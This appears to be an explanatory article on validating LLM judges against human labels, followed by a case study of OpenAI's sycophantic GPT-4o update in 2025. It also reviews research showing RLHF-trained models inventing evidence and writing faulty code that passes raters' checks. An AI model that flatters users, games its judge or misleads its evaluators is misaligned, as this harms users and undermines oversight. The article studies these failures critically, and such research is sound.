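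Several people should label the same items, so that the developer can compare how often the judge agrees with people to how often people agree with one another. To save effort, they can all label some of the items and divide up the rest. For *GeopoliticalQA* (2026), three analysts each rated 100 shared items and about 50 of their own, which gave 250 different items in all. The other two analysts agreed with the first analyst on 78% of ratings, with the second on 69%, and with the third on 79%. A judge that agrees with the second analyst 69% of the time therefore does as well as the other two analysts did.

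Validation is less reliable when pairs of raters label too few of the same items. SnipVote's *LLM Judge Validation Under Sparse Overlap* (2026), an AI-written summary of a September paper, reports that with a 5% overlap between pairs of raters, developers can make the wrong decision about deploying a judge 25% of the time. They can also pick the wrong judge as the best of ten 65% of the time, compared with 90% if they picked at random. The summary recommends an overlap of about 25% for judges that are not borderline. It also recommends spreading the shared items across informative subgroups, which can halve the number of good judges wrongly rejected.

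Having two people label more of the same items gives a more precise estimate of how often they agree. If both label 5% of 400 items and agree on 15 of those 20, their true rate of agreement could plausibly be from 53% to 89%. If both label 25% and agree on 75 of 100, the range narrows to between 66% and 82%.

### Why raw agreement misleads

Most of a good policy's outputs are good, so a judge that passes everything will usually agree with people. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested whether LLMs could find faulty items in BLiMP, a grammar benchmark of sentence pairs. A panel of LLMs agreed with the human majority on 94.9% of pairs, while a single person agreed on 86.9%. But the person found 47% of the faulty pairs and the panel only 11%. The person's agreement rate was lower because they also raised many more false alarms. Since 5.5% of the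 pairs were faulty, a validator that never flagged anything would have agreed with the majority on 94.5% of pairs.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) describes the same problem with a judge that decided whether citations were real. Its system scored 96%, but that result could not rule out that the judge called every citation real. The researchers therefore labelled a second sample of 150 citations, chosen to include more fabricated ones, without seeing the system's evidence. Weighted accuracy on this sample was 71.9%, against a baseline of 54.6%. The two scores aren't directly comparable because the second sample was deliberately harder.

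Average error can mislead too. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a judge that rated code from 1 to 5. An automated optimiser replaced the judge's rubric with a placeholder. The scoring program could then no longer read the judge's replies, so it silently recorded a 3 for everything. The average difference from the human scores fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the optimiser selected the broken version.

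Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) gives the standard formula:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement, and Pₑ is the agreement expected if the judge and the raters kept their overall pass rates but gave their verdicts independently. In *MSI-Bench*, the judge and people agreed on 82.6% of items. The judge passed 60.2% of items and people passed 61.9%. If their verdicts were independent, both would pass an item 37.3% of the time and both would fail it 15.2% of the time, so Pₑ is about 0.524. Kappa is then (0.826 − 0.524) / (1 − 0.524), or 0.63, which is lower than the observed agreement.

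Norman (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, warns that raw agreement systematically overstates how well judges can tell answers apart. The study covered 21 judges from nine providers and about 541,000 verdicts. It also reports that judges could be highly consistent across repeated tests yet severely biased by the order of the answers, so rerunning a judge is no substitute for checking its verdicts against human labels.

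Kappa can be low because the question is hard to label rather than because the judge is poor. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), an expert and an LLM judge labelled 320 chatbot replies to users who had disagreed with the chatbot. A second expert labelled 100 of the replies without seeing the other labels. On the hardest question, kappa was 0.52 between judge and expert and 0.54 between the two experts, so the distinction was difficult for people as well. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* that rating criteria often allow more than one valid interpretation. A developer who keeps every rater's label, not just the majority label, can see where this happens.

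Kappa still combines two kinds of error that have different consequences, passing bad outputs and rejecting good ones. Suppose 20 of 1,000 outputs are bad, and the judge rejects 10 of them along with 10 good ones. Raw agreement is 98% and kappa is 0.49, but neither number shows that half the bad outputs passed. Sensitivity, the share of good outputs that the judge passes, is 99%, and specificity, the share of bad outputs that it rejects, is 50%.

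When failures are very rare, even a judge with high sensitivity raises mostly false alarms. If one message in 10,000 has a serious fault and the judge wrongly rejects 1% of good messages, it will raise about 100 false alarms for each real fault. Russell (2026) reports in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* that only 0.6% of the failures flagged by judges at MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, were real. The company started requiring several runs of a judge to agree on a failure, chose a suitable model for each judge, and softened the rubrics. The share of correct flags rose to 49%, and the judges still caught every example in a synthetic set of egregious failures. That set could not show whether the changes made the judges miss more of the milder failures.

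### Whether the judge could replace a rater

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turned the comparison with human agreement into a statistical test. Several people label the same items. For each person in turn, the developer checks whether that person's labels or the judge's labels better match those of the other people. Suppose Ana labels an item "fail" while Ben, Carol and the judge label it "pass". The judge matches Ben and Carol better than Ana does, so the item counts as a success for the judge. If Ana had also chosen "pass", the tie would still count as a success for the judge.

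The judge's advantage probability is the share of items on which it does at least as well as the person. The test accepts the judge as a replacement if it matches or beats at least half of the people, with a small allowance for the money and time it saves. Calderon and colleagues tested six LLMs on ten datasets and found that the LLMs could sometimes replace people. Closed models such as GPT-4o did better than open ones, and the prompting technique affected the judge's quality.

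*STATe-of-Thoughts* (Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues, 2026) used this test to check whether GPT-5-mini could judge persuasive writing. Each of 288 participants read 10 of 50 pairs of arguments for banning single-use plastics and picked one argument from each pair. The judge's advantage probability was 0.841.

That number is less impressive than it looks, because ties count in the judge's favour. If everyone picked at random, the judge would agree with a given person half the time. It would side with the larger group in about half of the remaining cases, so its score would be about 0.75.

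The judge agreed with the majority on 72.0% of pairs, while two participants agreed with each other only 56.0% of the time. Comparing these rates makes the judge look better than it is, because the majority view of nearly 60 people is much more stable than one person's choice. If two people agree 56% of the time, the average person can side with the majority at most 67% of the time. The judge did slightly better than that, but with only 50 pairs the difference could be due to chance.

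Krippendorff's alpha among the participants was 0.118, barely above chance. Bamberger and colleagues conclude that the judge is well aligned with human judgment on this topic. The judge is about as good as one extra participant, but on this question one participant's choice predicts another's poorly.

The original test requires the same people to label every item. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a random sample of items and several human labels for each, then replaces one of the labels with the judge's. The judge passes if agreement among the labels is not meaningfully worse than when all of them are human. About 100 items were often enough for the test. LLMs passed in about half of the set-ups, and whether they passed depended mainly on the task.

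Developers shouldn't run such comparisons only on items that people disagreed about. Selecting those items lowers the measured agreement among the people, which makes the judge look better by comparison. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) shows that a human rater put in the judge's place can gain the same apparent advantage. Developers can avoid this by using one group of raters to identify the disputed items and a different group as the benchmark.

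### Correcting the judge's pass rate

Developers often report the share of outputs that a judge passes as if it were the share that people would accept. The judge passes most good outputs and some bad ones, so its pass rate is:

pass rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for the true rate gives the correction that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend:

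true rate = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The formula dates from 1978, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. To apply it to a judge, the developer estimates the judge's sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set of outputs that both people and the judge have labelled.

In an invented example, a judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70, and passes 80% of a policy's outputs. The true rate of good outputs is (0.80 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1), or about 0.83. The developer then trains the policy against this judge, and the policy learns to write bad outputs that the judge accepts. Specificity drops to 0.40 as a result, while sensitivity rises to 0.95.

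| | Before optimisation | After optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Share that people would accept | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Judge's sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Judge's specificity | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Judge's pass rate | 0.80 | 0.845 |
| Estimate from the old calibration set | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Estimate from fresh labels | 0.83 | 0.70 |

The raw pass rate rises by 4.5 percentage points. The estimate corrected with the old calibration set rises by about 8 points, to (0.845 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60, or 0.91, although quality has fallen by 13 points. Fresh labels on the new policy's outputs give the correct estimate of (0.845 + 0.40 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.40 − 1), or 0.70.

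Lee and colleagues show that their estimate remains unbiased when the calibration and test sets contain different proportions of good and bad outputs, as long as the judge catches the same share of the bad ones in both. This may hold when the test questions are harder, but it tends to fail when a model has been trained against the judge.

Low specificity is common even without such training. *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from AICET, a research group at the National University of Singapore, describes 14 LLMs that checked feedback on 366 faulty Python programs. Most nearly always accepted the feedback, correct or not. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias* reports that a regression-based correction reduced the largest error to 1.2%, half that of the best method of combining judges. The correction needed human labels for the feedback from five of the models, which took about 200 person-hours.

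### How many labels the correction needs

The calibration set limits how precise a corrected estimate can be. In the example, suppose people label 200 random outputs and the judge scores so many others that its pass rate is known almost exactly. The corrected estimate then has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points before optimisation and 13 afterwards. If the developer ignored the judge and counted how many of the 200 outputs people accepted, the margins would be about 5 and 6 points.

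With this judge, the correction makes the estimate worse than a plain count. A judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95 would be worth using because it would reduce the margin after optimisation to about 3 points. Lee and colleagues give a general account of when a corrected judge produces a more precise estimate than human labels alone. They also suggest labelling about ten good and ten bad outputs first, then using the results to decide how to divide the remaining labels between the two kinds.

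A newer method, prediction-powered inference, starts from the human labels and uses the judge to refine them:

estimate = human pass rate on the labelled sample + λ × (judge's pass rate on other outputs − judge's pass rate on the labelled sample)

If the judge scores the unlabelled outputs higher on average than the labelled ones, the labelled sample probably contained too many bad outputs by chance, so the estimate goes up. The weight λ depends on how informative the judge is. It is close to 0 for a useless judge, which leaves the estimate close to the plain human count.

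*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends this approach when judge labels greatly outnumber human ones, for example 1,000 judge labels and 50 human labels. How many human labels it saves depends on the squared correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones. If the squared correlation is 0.5, combining the two sets in this example gives about the same precision as 95 human labels alone.

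### Calibration shared between models

In May 2026, Fiedler showed in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that if a developer comparing two models saves money by calibrating the judge on one model's outputs and using the result for both, the better model can look worse.

Fiedler measured judge quality with Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes good and bad outputs equally often. The correction formula divides by J, so a small J magnifies any error in the numerator. With a J of 0.09, a 1-point error in the pass rate becomes an 11-point error in the estimate.

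The experiment used exam questions with known answers, so Fiedler could calculate J without human raters. Two judges graded answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

| Subject | Judge | J on Gemma's answers | J on Qwen's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

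The differences in mathematics were small enough to be due to chance, but those in biology were not. In biology, where the problems were more severe, a comparison with shared calibration gave a negative difference in accuracy with high confidence, although the true difference was positive.

Fiedler also simulated two models whose true accuracy differed by 5 points. When the judge's J was 0.3 on the first model and 0.6 on the second, the comparison based on shared calibration was further from the truth than the judge's raw scores. Prediction-powered inference was more accurate because it used separate human labels for each model.

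Fiedler recommends estimating J for each model, with a confidence interval, before sharing any calibration. If the interval for the difference in J between models excludes zero, the developer should not share it. If the interval includes zero, sharing may still be unsafe, because a small calibration set can miss a real difference. The same caution applies to two checkpoints (saved versions) of one policy. In the invented example, optimisation reduced J from 0.60 to 0.35.

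### From 80% agreement to 51.9%

Testing a judge on the cases used to improve it can also give a misleading result. Wahi's code-quality judge exactly matched the human reference score on 12 of the 15 code directories used to tune its prompt (80%). With the same prompt, it matched on 28 of the full set of 54 (51.9%), which implies a match on only about 16 of the other 39 (41%).

Wahi attributes the drop to overfitting, and luck alone can produce a large drop. If 20 versions of a prompt would each match the human labels on 52% of cases in the long run, and their errors were independent, the best would match on about 75% of a set of 15 cases on average. There would be a 40% chance that at least one matched on 80% or more.

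The labels could also explain part of the drop. Senior engineers scored the 15 tuning directories and settled disagreements by consensus. For the other 39, Wahi used scores from a strong model tuned to come within 0.3 points of the engineers' scores on average. The 51.9% therefore mostly measures agreement with another model, and agreement with engineers on those 39 directories might have been higher or lower.

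*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* advises developers to tune a judge on one set of labelled cases and test it on a separate set. Adjusting the prompt even slightly after looking at disagreements in the test set counts as tuning, because it makes the judge's remaining errors look smaller than they are.

Human labels can contain mistakes. In another of Wahi's systems, a program converted contract reviewers' feedback into labels and recorded a clause as acceptable whenever a certain piece of text was missing. One contract lacked required tax clauses but was labelled compliant. An AI agent correctly reported the omission, but the judge marked the report as wrong, and the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions.

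Someone should read the disagreements between the judge and the human labels before counting them against the judge. Some will come from recording errors, and others from raters who changed their criteria partway through. Even a correctly recorded label may reflect what the rater liked at a glance rather than what they would want on reflection. Any case read for this purpose should not then influence the judge's prompt.

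### Spending a small label budget

A developer who can collect only a few hundred labels should reserve some for the outputs the judge scores highest, rather than use them all on a random sample of ordinary outputs, because optimisation selects for high-scoring outputs. If people like the top-scoring outputs less than those with middling scores, the judge is unsafe to optimise against, however well it agrees with people on average.

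Labeling outputs on which two judges disagree is also an efficient way to find errors. When one judge passes an output and the other rejects it, at least one of them differs from the human label, so each label exposes an error. But this method can't find errors that both judges make.

Labels chosen in these ways need weighting to give an overall estimate. For example, two judges disagree on 1,000 of 10,000 outputs, and people label 100 of the disputed outputs and 100 of the undisputed ones. They accept 40 of the disputed outputs and 85 of the undisputed ones. The plain average is 62.5%, but disputed outputs make up only a tenth of the total, so the correct estimate is 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 85%, or 80.5%. *Reducing Human Effort to Validate LLM Relevance Judgements via Stratified Sampling* (Merlo, Marchesin and colleagues, 2026) proposes sampling by group to reduce the work of checking LLM judges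 of search results.

The developer should also spread the labels over several checkpoints, since one check cannot show when quality began to fall. Each check should use the same prompts, so that easier or harder requests don't affect the labels. Raters should see outputs from different checkpoints in random order, without knowing which is newer. They should also relabel a few outputs from earlier checks, to show whether they have become stricter or more generous.

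There is no standard schedule for checking a judge against human labels. Kleinkop and colleagues revised a judge's prompt at increasing intervals, after 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417 cases, and also tried waiting until the judge's recent error passed a threshold. Neither method was best in every setting. Increasing intervals are risky when the judge is used to train a policy, because the policy may learn to exploit the judge only late in the run. Checks should be at least as frequent towards the end of training as at the start, with an extra check whenever the judge's scores jump.

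With 800 labels and four checkpoints, a developer could spend 200 labels at each in the following way.

| Outputs to label at each checkpoint | Labels | What they are for |
|---|---|---|
| Random outputs | 100 | Estimating the share people accept |
| 25 of the same outputs, by a second person | 25 | Measuring human agreement |
| Highest-scoring outputs | 40 | Finding faults that the judge rewards |
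| Outputs on which two judges disagree | 35 | Finding errors that only one judge makes |

At two minutes per label, this would take about 27 hours of labeling. Over the whole run, it would also provide 100 outputs with labels from two people. The random samples are just large enough to detect a fall like the one in the invented example, from 83% to 70%. The developer would probably miss a fall of 5 points without many more labels.

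## The 2025 ChatGPT update that users liked and OpenAI withdrew

A judge that accurately predicts people's choices can still mislead a developer if those choices are a poor guide to what people want. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, after a trial in which users seemed to like the new version. Three days after completing the release, the company began to withdraw the update because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them when it should have questioned or corrected them.

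### Thumbs-up clicks as a reward

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains an update. OpenAI fine-tunes a model on examples of ideal answers, then applies reinforcement learning with several reward signals. These reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. The weight of each signal affects what the model learns.

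The April update combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change may have contributed to the sycophancy. It believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, so it probably amplified the shift. Memory also made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

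An invented example shows how a new reward can weaken an old one. A user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. The primary reward gives a frank answer 0.6 and a flattering one 0.4, while a reward based on clicks gives them 0.5 and 0.8. If clicks carry a quarter of the weight, the frank answer scores higher, 0.575 to 0.50, but if they carry half, the flattering answer does, 0.60 to 0.55. Once clicks carry more than 40% of the weight, training teaches the model to flatter, even though the primary reward hasn't changed.

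Other accounts are more definite about the cause. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that OpenAI's teams found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. The article draws on a New York Times investigation that included interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, infers that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the clicks and then overoptimised against it. Both explanations fit OpenAI's account, but the company changed several things at once, so nobody can tell from the release alone how much the clicks contributed.

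Clicks also come only from users who choose to click. Lambert thinks people click thumbs-down out of frustration, but wonders who regularly clicks thumbs-up. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) proposes using a heart emoji as the reward, partly because hearts correlate with longer-term measures such as whether users come back. That correlation would have given OpenAI little protection, because users also came back more often to the sycophantic GPT-4o.

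### The warning that OpenAI overrode

Before a launch, OpenAI scores a model on fixed sets of questions, known as offline evaluations. The April update's results generally looked good. The company then ran a small A/B test, in which some users get the new version and the rest keep the old one. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, one candidate, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

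OpenAI's experts also talk to each new model at length, a test the company calls a "vibe check". Some felt this model was slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although the Model Spec explicitly discourages it, so it had to weigh a subjective impression against good numbers. The company launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

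Accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH validated users too readily and opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts can be true if the discussion took place outside the formal testing. If the team was specifically concerned about sycophancy, OpenAI could have tested for it before launch by giving the old and new versions a few dozen bad ideas and comparing how much each version praised them.

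OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April, and complaints began at once. One user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". Late on Sunday 27 April, the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

The version before HH was sycophantic too. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI reverted to its March update to keep that update's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. Comparing HH only with the version before it would therefore have understated HH's sycophancy.

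OpenAI promised to treat behavioural faults, such as deception or a poor personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before launches, offer some users an optional early trial, and give more weight to hands-on testing. The last promise may be hard to keep because, as Lambert explains, models that feel odd are common, their faults are hard to pin down, and researchers are used to trusting what they can measure. A developer could make testers' impressions easier to weigh by recording their doubts before each launch and counting how often those doubts turn out to be right.

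### Why three measures agreed

The A/B test gave OpenAI three kinds of evidence about users, and the experts gave it a fourth.

| Check | What it records | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | A user's quick reaction to one answer | Whether the answer was true or useful |
| Side-by-side choice | Which of two answers a user likes more | Faults that both answers share |
| Usage | Whether people come back | Why they come back |
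| Expert reading against the Model Spec | Whether the model behaves as the developer intended | What users want, if the developer has misjudged it |

Someone who enjoys praise may, for that reason, click thumbs-up, choose the more flattering answer and come back the next day. Agreement between the first three measures is therefore weak evidence, as is agreement between judges that share a bias. The clicks were even less independent because OpenAI used them both in the A/B test and as a reward in training, so a higher thumbs-up rate partly showed that the model had learned what OpenAI trained it to do.

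Users also see only their own conversations, so someone who hears that their plan is brilliant can't tell that the model praises almost every plan. An expert can test for this by submitting a good plan and a bad one and comparing the replies. The later goblin habit was also hard to spot in a single answer.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute the complaints after launch to OpenAI's most vocal users, so the typical user may still have liked HH as much as the A/B test suggested. If so, the test measured immediate preference correctly, and OpenAI's mistake was to treat that preference as sufficient reason to launch.

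### Earlier evidence that approval can mislead

Researchers had documented the risk well before 2025. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed 15,000 human comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset. They used GPT-4 to record how the two answers in each comparison differed on 23 features, then used a regression to estimate how much each feature affected people's choices. Agreement with the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer people chose. The effects were modest, with each feature changing an answer's chance of being chosen by at most about 6 percentage points, and truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

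The researchers then collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote several replies to a user who believed each one. The reward model for Claude 2 scored a persuasive sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers, who could not look up the facts, also usually chose the correction with an explanation, but did so less often as the misconceptions got harder.

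These rates are for unusually persuasive flattery, because the researchers had picked each sycophantic reply from 4,096 attempts. When they optimised ordinary answers, picking the best of up to 32 with the Claude 2 reward model reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured, while reinforcement learning increased two.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, showed that training can raise human approval without making answers more correct. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They paid people to judge whether the outputs were correct, with a bonus for accuracy. Raters had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. For the questions about passages, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on general chatbot preferences and one on judgments of this task.

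| Task | Rise in approval (points) | Raters' error rate before training | Raters' error rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Passages, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The outputs' correctness barely changed. With the task-specific reward, the share of wrong answers that raters accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The trained models learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence. In programming, the reward required a program to pass only two simple tests, because raters tended to check programs with a few simple tests of their own. The trained models wrote faulty programs that passed the raters' tests and were harder to read.

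The correct answers for the passages came from people with no time limit. Passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, so someone reading at a normal speed would read about a fifth of one in three minutes. Wen and colleagues therefore compared hurried human judgment with careful judgment, and training had widened the gap between them.

### What people approve of and what it does to them

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured approval and harm in the same people across three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants. In two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic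 chatbot for eight turns.

Participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9 to 15% higher in quality. They also rated themselves 13% more likely to return for advice in the two experiments for which the researchers give a percentage. But sycophancy made them 25 to 62% more convinced that they were in the right, and 10 to 28% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were smallest in conversations about real conflicts. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% apologised or admitted fault after sycophantic replies, compared with 75% after non-sycophantic ones.

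The researchers measured participants' intentions rather than their actions. Nobody had independently judged the real conflicts, so some participants may have been right to feel more confident. The experiments also had no neutral condition, because people often took neutral replies as endorsement.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used an automated classifier to find conversations with Anthropic's Claude that could distort users' beliefs, value judgments or actions. Severe cases were rare, and even the most common kind appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 of 1.5 million ordinary conversations. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a thumbs-up more often than average.

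Some users sent personal messages that Claude had drafted and later rejected them, telling Claude things like "it wasn't me". But most users who adopted and acted on false beliefs that Claude had endorsed kept believing them. The researchers suggest that the higher ratings may show a weakness of training on short-term preferences, but could also reflect "a robust human desire to defer".

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) question the broader claim that human feedback teaches models to flatter. They count agreement as sycophantic only if the user's claim calls for correction. An LLM grader scored how agreeable the answers were in three collections of human comparisons. The last column below covers only moral or interpersonal claims that the grader judged invalid. It shows the share of cases in which the chosen answer was more agreeable,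 minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

| Collection | Who chose | Chosen answer more agreeable | Chosen answer less agreeable | Difference on invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers in the role of users | 35.5% | 24.9% | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users of a public website | 28.4% | 19.8% | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | −2.3 points |

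In all three collections, the two answers were most often equally agreeable, and much of the preference for agreement was in cases where the user was right. Human feedback therefore doesn't always reward flattery. The result depends on who chooses and how the researchers ask. Chatbot Arena's voters are probably the most like ChatGPT users clicking a button, and they showed by far the strongest preference for agreement with invalid moral claims.

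Lambert quotes John Schulman, a co-author of the 2022 work on overoptimisation, who thinks sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and labels the answers. The three collections differ in too many other ways to test this explanation.

Automated judges can also encourage sycophancy without any clicks from users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with LLM judges whose rubrics either emphasised or suppressed values such as empathy and supportiveness. Inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher when the rubrics emphasised these values than when they suppressed them. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect; among randomly chosen values, some raised inappropriate agreement and others lowered it. In a separate test of 14 models, putting a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by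 about 7 points, which supports OpenAI's suspicion that memory can make sycophancy worse.

### Labels that record no stable preference

The experiments so far treat a rater's choice as a real preference, even if a misguided one. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that some labels don't record a preference at all. Drawing on decades of research into surveys, they sort labels into four types:

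- **Non-attitudes.** The rater has no view but has to answer.
- **Constructed preferences.** The rater forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out at the time.
- **Measurement artefacts.** The label reflects a confusing task or careless reading.
- **Genuine preferences.** The rater has a real view, though it may not be fully settled.

They propose four tests to tell these apart. A developer can show a rater the same item later, reword it, change the order of the options, or compare the rater's answers to different items that raise the same issue. A rater with a genuine preference should give much the same answer each time. None of these tests would reveal that two raters consistently understand "helpful" differently, so the developer also needs to ask raters how they interpret the criteria.

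Ghafouri and colleagues applied the first two tests to PRISM and PluriHarms, two public datasets with ratings on 100-point scales. When the same person rated two very similar items, the ratings differed by at least 15 points in 19.9% of pairs in PRISM and 35.7% in PluriHarms. One person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to a similar request in different words.

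Most ratings were steadier than these examples. When two requests in PluriHarms had the same meaning, 70.8% of rating pairs were within 15 points of each other. In PRISM, the researchers classified 25 of 44 unstable ratings of identical items (57%) as non-attitudes, but the sample was small and included only cases where the ratings had changed.

Unstable ratings can still change a majority verdict. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the other half. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether the prompt was harmful. This doesn't show that the consistent raters were right, since someone who rates every prompt 100 is perfectly consistent. The researchers leave open whether filtering raters this way would produce better reward models.

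They also argue that careless raters can't explain all the inconsistencies, because these persisted among people who passed attention checks. A more elaborate statistical model of noise could account for some of the variation, they add, but it would treat a rater with no opinion much like one whose opinion depends on the wording. Because testing every label would be expensive, they suggest repeating a small subset of items.

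These tests probably wouldn't have caught the fault in GPT-4o. Random clicks on greetings mostly add noise, but users may prefer praise quite consistently. A user might choose the flattering answer every time the comparison is repeated and still regret following its advice.

### Whose judgment should count

Some people would say that OpenAI should not have overridden a preference that users had expressed in three ways. The experts who doubted the update were OpenAI's own employees, and the company says their work involves "judgment and taste". *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first post on the withdrawal, accepts that one default personality can't suit 500 million weekly users. In a related warning, *Who's in Charge?* says that an AI that replaces a user's values with its own risks disempowering the user, even if the aim is to help.

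Later events gave this argument some support. In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which was less validating and, according to experts, safer. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some users complained that it was colder and felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI then let customers choose among personalities such as "candid" and "friendly".

The opposing argument is that a click is only one expression of what a person wants. The people who regretted sending Claude's messages rejected their own earlier choice without adopting a developer's taste. OpenAI takes a version of this position when it says it is responsible for interpreting user feedback correctly. A public document such as the Model Spec also makes the developer's judgment less arbitrary, because outsiders can read the standard and dispute it. But the developer still writes the standard, and OpenAI said it was exploring ways to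 gather broader, democratic feedback on ChatGPT's defaults.

Developers have a commercial interest in this dispute because they benefit when satisfied users return often. In October 2025, an internal OpenAI memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. A company that defers to users' clicks can therefore be serving itself at least as much as it respects its users.

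### Checks that could separate the two views

The two sides disagree about what users would choose if they had more time or information. If users would then reject the flattering answer, the developer can appeal to their judgment instead of its own taste. The developer has weaker grounds for overriding users who would still choose that answer.

In *RLHS* (2025), participants used a chatbot to help decide whether to buy something, then rated their satisfaction before and after learning more about the outcome. At first, a model trained on immediate feedback scored slightly higher than one trained on simulated hindsight. At the second rating, satisfaction with the immediate-feedback model fell sharply, and the hindsight model scored higher.

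Users who still believe something false need to rate the answer again after a fact-check, not just after a delay. Ideally, the fact-check comes from a source that doesn't know which model wrote the answer. Suppose 400 users each choose between a frank and a flattering answer about their own business plan, and 60% choose the flattering one. A week later, half of them choose again without new information, and 57% pick the flattering answer. The other half first read an independent check of the claims in both answers, and 35% pick the flattering one. The 22-point difference between the groups estimates the effect of the check, with a margin of error of about 10 points. Without the first group, the developer couldn't distinguish this effect from the ordinary instability that Ghafouri and colleagues describe.

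Informed raters, such as an accountant who reads the business plan, can judge whether the advice is sound, and they have no personal reason to enjoy the flattery. But they can't tell whether the user wanted encouragement more than advice, so their ratings can't replace the user's own informed choice. The user's choice isn't enough either when the answer affects other people. If a chatbot persuades someone not to apologise, the other person in the conflict is also harmed but never rates the answer.

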